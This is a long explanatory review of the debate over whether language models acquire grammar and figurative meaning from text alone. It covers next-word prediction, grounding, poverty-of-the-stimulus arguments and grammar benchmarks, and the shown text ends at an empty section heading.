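# Whether language models learn syntax and figurative language from text alone

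## What the question asks and how models learn from text

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. By repeatedly picking a likely word and adding it to the text, it can write an essay or hold a conversation. Its sentences are almost always grammatical, and it can explain what many idioms and metaphors mean. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what this shows. Some think patterns in text are enough to learn a language from. Others think that learning grammar requires something built in, or that learning meaning requires experience of the things words stand for, and that a model without these only imitates language well.

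The debate is older than today's language models. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, trace word prediction back to the mathematician Claude Shannon around 1950. From 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky argued against statistical models of language, and for about 25 years, until the early 1990s, most researchers worked with symbolic rules instead. Statistical methods returned through speech recognition, and neural networks followed.

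Syntax is the set of rules by which words combine into phrases and sentences. In English, for example, a verb agrees with its subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Such rules apply to phrases, regardless of which words are next to each other. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the first five words form a phrase that contains a smaller phrase, "the cabinet". Linguists call this nesting hierarchical structure. The verb agrees with "keys", the main noun of the larger phrase, even though "cabinet" comes right before the verb.

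Figurative language covers expressions that mean something other than what they literally state. An idiom is a fixed phrase whose meaning does not follow from its words, as when "kick the bucket" means "die". A metaphor describes one thing as if it were another ("Her lawyer is a shark"), and a simile makes the comparison openly ("Her lawyer is like a shark"). These make different demands on a reader. Nothing about buckets leads to death, so people simply have to memorize the idiom. The shark they can work out, provided they know what sharks are supposed to be like and see that aggression carries over to the lawyer while the fins do not. (Some linguists go further and treat metaphors as systematic mappings between whole domains of experience, such as argument as war.)

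### Predicting the next word

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English tokens are whole words, but tokenizers split other languages more finely. Jurafsky and Martin show a 12-word German title split into 27 tokens. For each position in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In their textbook's toy example, which has a vocabulary of four tokens, the probabilities after "So long and thanks for" are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

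During training nobody has to supply the right answer, because the next word is already there in the text. The model's error at each position, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

$$\text{loss}_t = -\log p(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_t)$$

If the next token is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, and if it is "that", the loss is 2.53. A model that was certain of the right token would have a loss of zero. The formula uses only the probability of the actual token, but the probabilities must add up to one, so any probability the model gives to wrong tokens leaves less for the right one.

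The training program averages these losses over a stretch of text and changes each of the network's parameters (its internal numbers) slightly in the direction that lowers the average. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the model always predicts the next token from the true preceding text, even where its own earlier prediction was wrong. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

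The formula doesn't mention grammar, but grammar can still affect the result, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two models give identical predictions up to "The keys to the cabinet". The first then makes the verb agree with the nearest noun, giving "is" a probability of 0.30 and "are" 0.05. The second makes the verb agree with the subject, giving "is" 0.05 and "are" 0.30. The text continues with "are".

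| Token to predict | Probability, nearest-noun model | Loss | Probability, subject model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| to | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| cabinet | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| are | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Average | | 3.50 | | 3.14 |

Predicting one verb better lowers the average loss from 3.50 to 3.14, so training moves a model's parameters toward the second kind of behaviour. The effect is weaker than the table suggests, because the two models would do equally well on most sentences, such as those beginning "The keys are". Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 verbs have a noun of the wrong number between them and their subject. The nearest-noun model then has an extra loss of 1.79 on each of those 50 and none on the rest, which averages about 0.09 per verb. This difference is small, but it consistently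 favours the same behaviour over trillions of tokens.

A lower loss shows that a model predicts agreement better, but not how. The model may have learned something like the rule, or it may rely on surface cues, patterns of word order or frequency that give the right answer without the rule. For example, it could predict "are" because that word often appears soon after "keys to the", without tracking the sentence's structure. Much of the argument about syntax in language models is over which of these training produces.

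### Learning from the company words keep

Linguists use the term distributional learning for learning about words and sentences only from which words occur together and in what order. The American linguist Zellig Harris proposed in 1954 that the contexts in which a linguistic unit occurs characterize that unit. In 1957 the British linguist J. R. Firth wrote that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". People often trace the theory to this line, according to *Could the Road to Grounded, Neuro-symbolic AI be Paved with Words-as-Classifiers?* (2025). Someone who doesn't know the word "difficult" but keeps finding it near "decision" and "steep hill", where "hard" also appears, can conclude that the two words have similar meanings.

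Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026), in *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*, recall that American linguists of Harris's generation thought one could define a grammar from a body of recorded utterances without reference to meaning. Their ideal was a "discovery procedure", a mechanical method that takes in the utterances and produces the grammar. Vázquez Martínez and Yang ask whether language models are such a procedure.

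The term describes the evidence a learner gets, but it is easily taken as a claim about what the learner acquires. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) object to that inference in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* because people learn to speak from sound, and nobody infers that they can represent only sounds.

### Three readings of "without knowledge of the world"

People often ask whether a model can learn language "without knowledge of the world". The phrase can mean without sensory contact with things, without anything built in before training, or without facts picked up from text. Two people who give opposite answers may be interpreting the phrase differently.

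Grounding is a connection between words and what they stand for, made through perception or action rather than through other words. A model trained only on text has none. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes the content of such a model's word entries as inferred from neighbouring words, never drawn from the senses. But the people who wrote the text had senses, and what they wrote about lemons comes from having tasted them. The question is how much of that sensory experience their writing preserves.

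Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, give part of an answer in the language of information theory. Let M be what a speaker means, U the words uttered and C the context. Then

$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

The left side is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains for someone who has only the words. On the right, the first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the context, which is usually small because people mostly understand each other. The second term is the uncertainty that only the context can remove. For example, someone who hears "He kicked the bucket" in a barn beside an overturned pail can be fairly sure it is literal, but someone who has only the sentence has to guess. Cheng and Cotterell use this equation to derive an upper limit on how often any system can recover a speaker's meaning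 from the words alone, and more training text cannot raise that limit.

How much the ceiling matters for a language model depends on how much of the context is in writing. Cheng and Cotterell count the earlier conversation as context, and a model that reads a whole page has that part. In a novel, the previous paragraph will usually make clear whether there is a pail. The ceiling matters most when the text doesn't describe the situation. Two disputes depend on this interpretation: whether meaning needs experience of the world at all, and whether a model's lack of senses affects how it handles figurative language about touch, taste or the body.

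If "from text alone" means that the learner starts with nothing built in, no machine or child qualifies. "The keys are" fits both the nearest-noun rule and the subject rule, so a learner needs an inductive bias that makes it prefer one of them. A language model's bias comes from the design of the network and the training procedure. Futrell and Mahowald describe this bias as a collection of soft constraints, some specific to language and some useful for many tasks. They contrast it with an older picture in which the child has a ready-made grammar with a few switches to set.

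The open question is therefore whether the bias has to contain rules of grammar. The "poverty of the stimulus" argument concludes that it does, based on the claim that children hear too little to learn some rules. The amount of text matters a great deal here. Vázquez Martínez and Yang estimate that the two- and three-year-olds in their study had heard 10 to 20 million words, and Llama 3.1 405B was trained on roughly a million times as much text. If a model needs so much more text than a child, its success does not refute the claim that the child began with a head start. The disputes over whether prediction yields a grammar, and whether it can do so from as much text as a child hears, concern this reading of the question.

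A model trained on text learns many facts. Jurafsky and Martin point out that "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by flowers" can teach a model that all three are flowers, and that "The square root of 4 is 2" can teach it some arithmetic. The model gains this world knowledge without grounding. People dispute whether its grammar or its grasp of metaphor depends on that knowledge.

Researchers cannot simply remove the facts from a model, but they can test it on sentences in which facts and familiar phrases give little help. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) rebuilds a standard test of English grammar with rarer and rarer words. A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence of a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. In the original test, 9.3% of the closely linked word pairs, such as a verb and its object, never occur together in a large corpus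 of American English, compared with 86.3% in the rarest version. The average accuracy of seven base models (models trained only to predict text) fell only slightly, from 79.7% to 76.0%.

Losses were larger on rules that depend on particular words. "Splicers weren't readjusted" is grammatical and "Splicers weren't flounced" is not, because "flounce" normally takes no object, which a learner has to know. Human judges also did worse on the rare-word versions of such items. Most of this grammar, then, seems to require few facts. The shark metaphor is different because it depends on facts, and a model without senses has only those it took from text. This reading is disputed, both on whether grammar is separate from meaning and on whether models interpret metaphors or recall them.

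### Which models can test the question

Only a base model, which is trained just to predict text, directly tests what a learner can get from text. Jurafsky and Martin divide the training of current systems into four stages, of which text prediction is the first. Developers then train the model on instructions paired with good responses, next on pairs of responses ranked by people or another model, and last on reasoning problems whose answers a program can check. Cheng and Cotterell note that rankings by people contain information about successful communication that raw text does not.

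The leading systems also learn from more than text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video, though some of the audio and video was in the form of transcripts and captions. It also lists synthetic data generated by the company's earlier models. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepts images as well as text and went through "substantial post-training". If either system explains a metaphor well, the text, the images and the human feedback may each have contributed, so the success does not by itself show what the system could have learned from text alone.

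How much the later stages of training change a model's command of language depends on the measure used. For *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026), linguists, philosophers and literary scholars wrote 236 open questions about language and literature, and human experts marked the answers of 17 models. The base version of Ministral 3 14B earned 2.5% of the possible marks, and its instruction-tuned version earned 34.9%. The base version of DeepSeek V3 earned 2.7% and the instruction-tuned version 40.5%, while the related reasoning model R1 reached 49.1%. Foster and colleagues conclude that the later training adds linguistic competence piece by piece.

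The results don't support a claim that strong. The prompts and the limits on answer length differed between base and tuned models, and a base model only continues a text, so it may not answer a question it is given. The questions also call for explicit analysis. One of them asks for a linguistic analysis of "precutatording aferts can be retrous", and many people with perfect grammar would score zero on it.

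White and Arase measured grammar in two ways, which gave different results for the effect of tuning. The first score compares the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair, as before. For the second, they asked the model whether each sentence was acceptable and compared the probabilities of "Yes". Guessing would give 50% on both.

| Model | Sentence probability, base | Sentence probability, tuned | Yes/no question, base | Yes/no question, tuned |
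|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 77.4% | 58.9% | 81.1% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.3% | 76.4% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76.6% | 75.2% | 85.9% | 87.2% |

Tuning sharply lowered Gemma's score by sentence probability but raised its score on the direct question to the best in the study. These opposite changes can hardly both reflect its grammar. White and Arase suggest that after tuning, the probability of a bare sentence partly reflects the habits of dialogue, which makes it a poorer measure of grammar. (They also write that tuning consistently lowers this score, but in their own figures Llama's score rises slightly.) A low score on sentence probability is therefore weak evidence that a tuned model's grammar is poor, as is a low score on exam questions for a base model.

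Evidence from inside the networks supports the same conclusion, at least for agreement. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compares five small models with their instruction-tuned versions, focusing on the parts of each network that handle subject-verb agreement in different languages. Tuning hardly changed how much those parts have in common across languages, which suggests that they were already in place once the models had learned to predict text. This report has no comparable evidence for metaphor, where instruction tuning could matter more.

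Even base models are becoming a less clean test of what can be learned from text alone. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), which describes a method for detecting machine-written text in training data, anyone using a large web crawl now has to presume that it contains such text in unknown amounts. A base model trained on a recent crawl therefore learns partly from sentences written by other models, some of which were trained with images and human feedback. Older base models, and models trained on small collections whose contents researchers have checked, largely avoid this problem.

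## The view that text is enough

Generative linguists, who follow the school Chomsky founded, hold that children are born with a universal grammar, a set of constraints on what a human language can be. They argue that without it no child could learn a language from the speech around them. *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (Piantadosi, 2024) argues that language models have learned grammar without any such constraints. Piantadosi made a stronger claim in the preprint, writing that the models undermine "virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language". Others who think that text teaches a great deal make smaller claims, which are harder to answer.

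### Piantadosi's argument against an innate grammar

Generative linguists have proposed specific constraints on grammar, such as that a question word can't belong to a gap inside certain phrases, called islands. "I know what the actress bought yesterday" is fine, but "I know what the actress bought the painting that depicted yesterday" is not, because the gap after "depicted" is inside an island. Developers didn't build this or any other constraint from generative theory into language models. They trained the models only to predict text, and the models still learned to form questions, make verbs agree and respect many islands. Piantadosi concludes that a learner doesn't need the constraints.

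The conclusion matters because linguists often claimed they could prove that innate constraints are necessary. They argued that no learner can acquire an infinite, productive system from examples alone, so part of syntax must be innate. Piantadosi cites later mathematical work showing that a learner can in principle find the right grammar among all possible computations from correct sentences alone. Such a learner doesn't need to be told that "The dog is believed is hungry" is wrong, because the best theory of the sentences it encounters excludes it.

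Chomsky objected that a child can't learn the values of a billion parameters in a childhood of 100 million seconds (about three years). Piantadosi answers that the same reasoning would rule out the brain, which has 80 billion neurons with thousands of connections each, more than the three billion base pairs of the human genome can specify. The objection assumes that a learner sets its parameters one at a time, but a single sentence can shift millions of a network's parameters at once.

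Piantadosi also claims that a trained model is a scientific theory of language, and explains this with a physicist who doesn't know whether a force weakens with distance or with the square of distance. The physicist can put both possibilities into one formula:

$$F(r,\alpha)=\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{r}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\frac{1}{r^{2}}$$

At a distance of 2 this gives 0.25 + 0.25α. If the measured force is 0.25, then α is 0 and the inverse-square law is right. The physicist has chosen between two theories by fitting a parameter. According to Piantadosi, training a language model does the same over a vastly larger space of theories, although nobody yet knows how to identify the chosen theory from the parameters.

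The linguists Rawski and Baumont replied that the argument commits a textbook fallacy, because the fact that models behave as people do doesn't show that they work the same way. Piantadosi accepts that the argument isn't deductive and answers that hardly any science is, since evidence usually makes a theory likelier without proving it. That is a good reason to take the models seriously, but a refutation requires more. The models' success does refute the claim that no learner without an innate grammar could acquire these rules from any amount of text. It doesn't settle the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, because the models read far more than a child hears. Piantadosi cites evidence that models learn most of their syntax from the first 10 to 100 million words, and predicts that small changes in design will let them learn from little data, but the argument about children survives if that prediction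 fails.

### Futrell and Mahowald's middle position

In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, the linguists Futrell and Mahowald (2025) use much of the same evidence as Piantadosi but don't share his conclusion. They think linguistic theory still contains the best description of what speakers know. In their view, models don't replace that theory, but they show that a learner can acquire rich structure without a built-in grammar. The article, in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, drew 25 commentaries. Some commentators doubted that its position was as moderate as it seemed, and two wrote that its "centrism is an illusion".

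Everyone in this dispute agrees that a learner needs an inductive bias. Generative linguists add that the bias must be a hard restriction, so that a child can't even consider some grammars. Statistics used to support them, because a model flexible enough to memorize its data was expected to do so and then fail on new cases, and the remedy was to restrict it. In the late 2010s researchers found that as they made networks more flexible, errors on new data first fell and then rose, as expected, but fell again past the size at which a network could memorize all its data. Statisticians call this double descent. Futrell and Mahowald favour the explanation that a very large network can represent all sorts of absurd hypotheses, but training steers it toward simple ones, so its bias is a preference rather than a restriction.

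Universal grammar was attractive partly because restrictions on the learner would explain both how children learn from so little and why the world's languages resemble each other. If learning doesn't require restrictions, one can still propose them, but they are no longer logically necessary. Futrell and Mahowald grant that the human bias may be innate, and even specific to language, but they dispute that it must be absolute and must consist of grammar.

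They argue that grammar can still be real in the sense of what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls a "real pattern", a description justified by how simple it makes behaviour to predict, however messy the machinery underneath. Beliefs are an example. Most people believe that the moon isn't made of cheese without ever having had the thought, so there is probably no particular thing in their heads that is the belief. "Subject of the sentence" could be equally real in a network in which no single component represents it.

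### The String Statistics Strawman

In their April 2026 reply to the commentaries, Futrell and Mahowald trace much of the resistance to one argument, which they name the String Statistics Strawman. (A string is a sequence of words, and the straw man is a caricature of language models.) In slightly simplified form it runs:

1. Language is a system of rules that generates sentences from underlying structures.
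2. Language models, like the Markov models of the 1950s, are statistical models trained on strings.
3. Chomsky showed in 1957 that the statistics of strings can't capture a system of that kind.
4. Therefore language models don't capture language.

A Markov model predicts the next word from the last few words by counting how often they have occurred together. Chomsky's evidence for step 3 was "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Neither had ever occurred, so a model that only counts would treat them alike, but any English speaker can tell that only the first is grammatical.

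Futrell and Mahowald reject the inference from steps 2 and 3 to step 4. The phrase "statistics of strings" changes meaning between steps 2 and 3. In step 2 it describes what the model learns from, and in step 3 it describes what a Markov model stores. Training a learner on strings does not imply that it can represent only strings.

It is easy to build a system that assigns probabilities to strings and also has phrases. For example, a toy grammar could start a sentence with "the key" or "the keys", each with probability 0.5. It then adds a phrase such as "to the cabinet" with probability 0.2, after each phrase adds another with the same probability, and ends with the verb that matches the first noun. Ignoring the choice of phrases, a plural subject with two added phrases followed by "are" has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.016. The same subject followed by "is" has probability zero,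 however many phrases come between them. A Markov model with a window of a few words cannot use the subject to predict the verb once the phrases fill the window. The toy grammar is a probabilistic context-free grammar, and there is a large literature on learning such grammars from strings alone.

Step 3 has also become harder to defend. In a January 2026 lecture, *What can language models tell us about language?*, Futrell gave a new pair of sentences built like Chomsky's. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, assigned "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily" about eight times the probability of the same words in reverse order.

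The reply works, but it only removes a reason for thinking that models couldn't have learned a grammar. It leaves open whether they have. Futrell and Mahowald say that the networks can in principle carry out the required computations, and that what they do after training is an empirical matter. Critics also don't need the strawman to make their case. For example, Katzir argues in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* against Piantadosi's claim that the models are serious theories of human linguistic cognition.

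Some of the evidence that Futrell and Mahowald cite supports their view. Ahuja and colleagues trained networks on English-like text in which the verb always stood right next to its subject, so "agree with the subject" and "agree with the nearest noun" fitted every sentence equally well. When tested on sentences where the two rules gave different answers, the networks followed the subject. Earlier, McCoy and colleagues had trained recurrent networks (an older design) to turn statements into questions, and those networks learned a rule based on word order. Ahuja and colleagues later got a rule based on sentence structure from the same data by changing what the network had to predict. So in both cases, the data alone didn't determine which rule a network would learn. Text can be enough for one learner and not for another, so anyone who holds this view has to say which learner they mean.

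### Meaning as relations among concepts

The usual objection about meaning, as opposed to grammar, is that a model trained only on text has no grounding. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, answer that reference, the link between a word and a thing, isn't what gives most words their meaning. "Justice" doesn't refer to any object. "Perpetual motion machine" can't refer to one, yet people reason about such machines easily. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people long used both terms without knowing this, so the terms can't have meant the same to them.

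The best example offered for this view is the postage stamp. A stamp could be made of clear glass, be bigger than a house, or exist only online. People would recognize all of these as stamps without having considered them in advance, because a stamp is roughly whatever you pay for and attach to a letter so that it gets delivered. The meaning of "stamp" lies in its links to "payment", "letter" and "delivery". When credit cards changed what counted as payment, the meaning of "stamp" changed too. Philosophers call this the conceptual role theory of meaning. The theory is about people and predates language models.

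If meaning lies in the relations between concepts, the question is whether text can convey those relations. Piantadosi and Hill think so, because human concepts produced the text. Astronomers could work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity caused those movements. Mathematicians have likewise shown that one can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a system with many dimensions from measurements of a single dimension over time. On this view, text preserves some information about how people use their concepts, and a good enough learner can recover part of that use. How much it recovers is an empirical question. Piantadosi and Hill say that one can't infer a model's meanings from its architecture, training data or training objective, and has to look at how its internal states relate to each other.

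One weakness of the analogy is that whether a projection preserves enough depends on what was projected, and the theorems don't show that writing preserves the taste of lemons. Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that it does. They treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, important for some words and irrelevant to others, and they allow that perception and action may produce the richest understanding. For words that do need reference, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports another defence from Mandelkern and Linzen. They argue that people can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because they belong to a community that has passed the name down. A model trained on that community's writing may inherit reference in the same way. The review also cites a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in natural language processing agreed that a model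 trained only on text could understand language in a nontrivial sense.

### Why metaphor should be learnable from text

Piantadosi and Hill don't discuss metaphor, but their argument applies to it. Text contains what a reader needs to interpret "Her lawyer is a shark". Writers mention sharks together with blood, prey and attack, and lawyers together with attacking a witness or going after the other side. They hardly ever mention lawyers together with fins. The metaphor's meaning is what the two descriptions have in common. Few people who use the metaphor have met a shark, so they too learned most of what they know about sharks from others.

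The same reasoning applies to metaphors more closely tied to the body. Someone who has felt the cold may call a reply cold, a welcome frosty and a friendship warm, or say relations have thawed. Millions of such choices create a pattern in text that links warmth with friendliness, and a learner can pick it up without ever feeling temperature. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), a defence of models' grasp of meaning, cautions that a model perceives only the "inferential traces" of such structures in language. One would therefore expect models to be weakest on sensations that people seldom describe because every reader already knows them.

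A second argument draws on construction grammar, a theory on which knowing a language means knowing many patterns, from very specific to very general. "Kick the bucket" is very specific. "Jog ___ memory" has a slot that takes "her" or "Bill's" but not "envelope's". The template behind "Lisa bought Mary a book" is very general and takes almost any suitable words. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (2026), the psychologist Gary Lupyan and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argue that a model that learns such patterns by prediction learns idioms and syntax in the same way. They add that people and models can interpret sentences full of nonsense words because the patterns constrain each other.

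Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas answer critics who call this *merely* pattern matching by arguing that pattern matching is an ingredient of intelligence and that human thought is full of it. Nearly all the adults they tested could define an even number, yet people often took numbers like 798 to be odd. When asked to pick out triangles, people left out the lopsided ones, and some insisted that those weren't really triangles. These findings make "it only matches patterns" a poor way to tell models from people, but they don't show that thinking is only pattern matching. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas accept that people can reason rigorously, which they attribute largely to tools such as notation, diagrams and language itself.

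### Where its holders differ

The sharpest disagreement is over whether a language model is a theory of language. The linguists Ambridge and Blything say that it is. Müller (2025), in *Large Language Models*, thinks Chomsky's claims about innateness are wrong and that the models' success makes this more plausible, but denies that the models are theories or that they refute Chomsky. A perfect replica of someone's brain would speak as well as the original, but linguists would still have to find out how. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) takes a position close to Futrell and Mahowald's and treats models as testbeds for linguistic hypotheses, provided that researchers train them in plausible conditions and test them carefully.

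They also disagree about whether language and reasoning are separate abilities. Piantadosi took the good grammar and poor logic of early 2023 models as evidence that the two are separate. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas think the same pattern matching underlies both. Futrell and Mahowald note that models have since become much better at reasoning, but they credit much of that to training that came after text prediction.

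Some who hold this view about grammar do not think that text is enough for all of language. Futrell and Mahowald agree with several commentators that there is "something off" about learning from co-occurrence without having anything to communicate. They expect models that interact with people, or act as agents with goals, to make up for this. They also say that it would count against their view of grammar if models turned out to have learned the same formal machinery that generative linguists describe, and that they would call this a striking victory for generative linguistics.

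## The view that prediction from text does not yield a grammar

Generative linguists hold that a grammar is something a speaker knows, and that a record of what people tend to say cannot replace it. Chomsky's 1957 example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", is grammatical but nonsensical, which shows that a sentence can be grammatical without being meaningful. Jahn (2002), in *Colorless Green Ideas Sleep Furiously*, calls this point evidence about the notion of grammar itself. Chomsky also used the example as evidence that being grammatical is not the same as being probable.

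GPT-2's preference for the grammatical order of a similar sentence weakens the second half of that example, but the distinction between likely and correct doesn't depend on it. Katzir (2026), in *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation*, sorts four strings of words by both properties:

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | Kim danced | The key to the cabinets were missing |
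| Improbable | The lettuce the cabbage saw absconded | The a dog saw |

A learner that confused likelihood with grammaticality would still judge "Kim danced" and "The a dog saw" correctly, but it could go wrong on sentences where the two differ. "The lettuce that the cabbage saw ran away" is odd but grammatical, while "The key to the cabinets were missing" contains a common error. In April 2023 Katzir asked GPT-4 whether "are" or "destroys" was the better next word after "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday". It chose "are", which is common but does not agree with the singular "duck". Katzir allows that later models may get such items right, but maintains that they would still have only likelihoods to go on. Whether comparing the likelihoods of two well-matched sentences can reveal a grammar is a separate technical question.

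These arguments leave room for statistics. Katzir keeps probabilities out of the grammar but accepts them in learning. Perkins, Feldman and Lidz (2026), in *Mind the gap*, built a learner of this kind for sentences like "What did David fix?". It starts with the knowledge that "fix" needs an object, detects that none follows the verb, and then counts which surface features of sentences occur with such missing objects. Trained on English spoken to children, it identified most of the sentences with a moved object. It learns from statistics, but its prior expectations about structure determine what it counts.

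### The poverty of the stimulus

The best-known argument for such prior expectations is the poverty of the stimulus. Chomsky coined the phrase, and Pullum and Scholz (2002), who criticize the argument, complain that others repeated the phrase before anyone had defined it. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) sets out the argument in five steps, which are easiest to follow using yes/no questions as an example.

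To turn "The boy is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the auxiliary (a helping verb such as "is" or "will") to the front: "Is the boy hungry?" A child could take the rule to be "front the first auxiliary" or "front the auxiliary of the main clause". The two rules differ on "The boy who is running is hungry". Fronting the first auxiliary gives "Is the boy who running is hungry?", which is not English. Fronting the main one gives "Is the boy who is running hungry?" The argument then runs:

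1. The child has to find the right rule among all the rules it could consider.
2. What the child hears is limited and fits several of them. "Is the boy hungry?" fits both of the rules above.
3. Children still settle on the right rule. In Crain and Nakayama's 1987 experiment, children from about four and a half consistently fronted the main auxiliary.
4. It isn't obvious how a general-purpose learner could pick that rule out from that evidence.
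5. So children must have biases specific to language that guide them to it.

Step 2 rests on counts by Yang and colleagues, who report that fewer than 0.2% of the sentences in speech to children are questions that would decide between the two rules. If a child hears 10 million words in sentences of about five words, that would be fewer than 4,000 such questions, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is enough.

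The argument is stronger for restrictions that no example sentence could reveal. Speakers can shorten "Who do you want to kiss?" to "Who do you wanna kiss?", but not "Who do you want to go?" to "Who do you wanna go?" Children hear plenty of "wanna", and nobody tells them where it is wrong, yet by about age four they judge these sentences much as adults do.

The move from step 4 to step 5 is the most contested. The biases could be general ones that happen to suit language, as Futrell and Mahowald think. Language models are relevant to this move because their designers gave them no rules of grammar. Generative linguists raise three separate objections: that models haven't learned the rules, that they learned them only from far more text than any child encounters, and that even a model that knew every rule would be the wrong kind of system to explain human language. People often confuse these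 objections and treat an answer to one as an answer to all.

### "Models have not learned the rules"

Katzir illustrates this with a rule that the linguist John Ross described in 1967. If two clauses joined by "and" describe the same person, and one of them has a gap where that person belongs, the other needs a gap too. "The woman that Sue met and that Tom will ask Ann about has left" is grammatical. Adding "the weather" after "about" fills the second gap and makes the sentence ungrammatical. When given a similar pair, GPT-4 preferred the ungrammatical sentence and called it clearer. Katzir and two colleagues had earlier tested four models on the same rule, and all four failed. Other researchers have found that models respect many island constraints, which limit where gaps can occur, so these failures concern finer points of syntax and do not suggest a general ignorance of it.

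In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025) used 26 prompts to ask o3-mini-high, a small OpenAI reasoning model, about grammar directly. When asked for an ungrammatical sentence, the model offered "Who did who see?", which is an ordinary question in the right context. It also judged 16 sentences, correctly rejecting all 11 ungrammatical ones but also rejecting three of the five that Murphy and colleagues count as grammatical.

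Some of these items are harsh tests of the model. It wrongly rejected "John likes Mary's picture of himself", which the usual textbook rule for "himself" would also reject. It accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", and missed the absent verb in "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John". Psycholinguists study both patterns as illusions because many people accept them at first. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that they have no human scores for comparison.

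"Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" is grammatical because "dog" can be a verb meaning "follow". The sentence means "dogs followed by dogs follow dogs". In the prompt that drew the most attention, Murphy and colleagues defined "glart" as both a group of alien creatures and the action of pleasing, which makes "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts" grammatical in the same way. They then added a sixth word that has no place in the structure, and the model labeled the result grammatical, as it did when they added three words.

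Futrell and Mahowald reply that many people would fail too. They are professional linguists, and they weren't sure how to answer, because the prompt leaves open whether "glart" can be a verb, whether it takes an object, and whether its subject is the one who pleases or the one who is pleased. When they tried it, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer that Murphy and colleagues intended. Its response also included the possibility that the roles are reversed, as they are between English "I like" and Spanish "me gusta". Their test differs slightly from the original, because the string they print has five words and a different order of endings. They add that they don't generally endorse testing models with single prompts.

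Their more important point is that a model may answer questions about grammar with different machinery from what it uses to write. Lupyan (2025) makes the same point in *Large language models have learned to use language*, using the example of a five-year-old who talks very well but can't draw a syntax tree. Lupyan also reports that base models seem unable to judge grammaticality when asked, although their word probabilities reflect it. They gain this ability after tuning on small sets of instructions that contain no grammar judgments.

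So the glarts prompt is poor evidence about whether prediction yields a grammar. It is a fairer test of Ambridge and Blything's claim that models are better than linguists at theoretical linguistics, which Murphy and colleagues were also addressing. If that claim is true, models should be able to answer the questions we expect a linguist to answer.

This objection is the easiest to answer with test results. Answering it would take systematic success on rare constructions, especially where the wrong form is more likely, and newer models can be tested as they appear. In 2023, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull made a similar prediction, without reporting a test of it. They wrote that a model might well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John won't talk to anyone, when it means that nobody can reason with him.

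### "Models need far more text than a child"

Katzir argues that a model of human learners should, at a minimum, learn what people learn from the same amount of language. He doesn't deny that a learner could get these rules from a large enough body of text. But he writes that if the next GPT learns Ross's rule from even more data, that would not change his argument, because children learned it from less.

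The comparison between models and children favors the models in some ways. Mandal and Sengupta (2026) point out in *Beyond Big Data* that children hear speech as continuous sound with no reliable gaps between words, whereas models receive text already split into tokens. Children have the advantage of seeing what people are talking about, though Katzir knows of no reason why that would help with Ross's rule.

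*Large language models are not about natural language* (Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues, 2025) also compares the roughly 20 watts a brain uses with the 70 megawatts xAI reportedly needed to run 100,000 chips in Memphis. We can infer very little from this difference in energy use about how many sentences a learner needs.

The right test is to train a model on language similar in amount and kind to what a child hears, then check whether it learns the rules children are known to have. Yang and colleagues did this with 10 to 50 million words and found some generalization on every rule they tested, though weaker than children's. A full success would undercut step 4 of the argument above, because it would show that a learner without rules of grammar can pick the right ones from the evidence a child gets.

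### "Models are the wrong kind of system"

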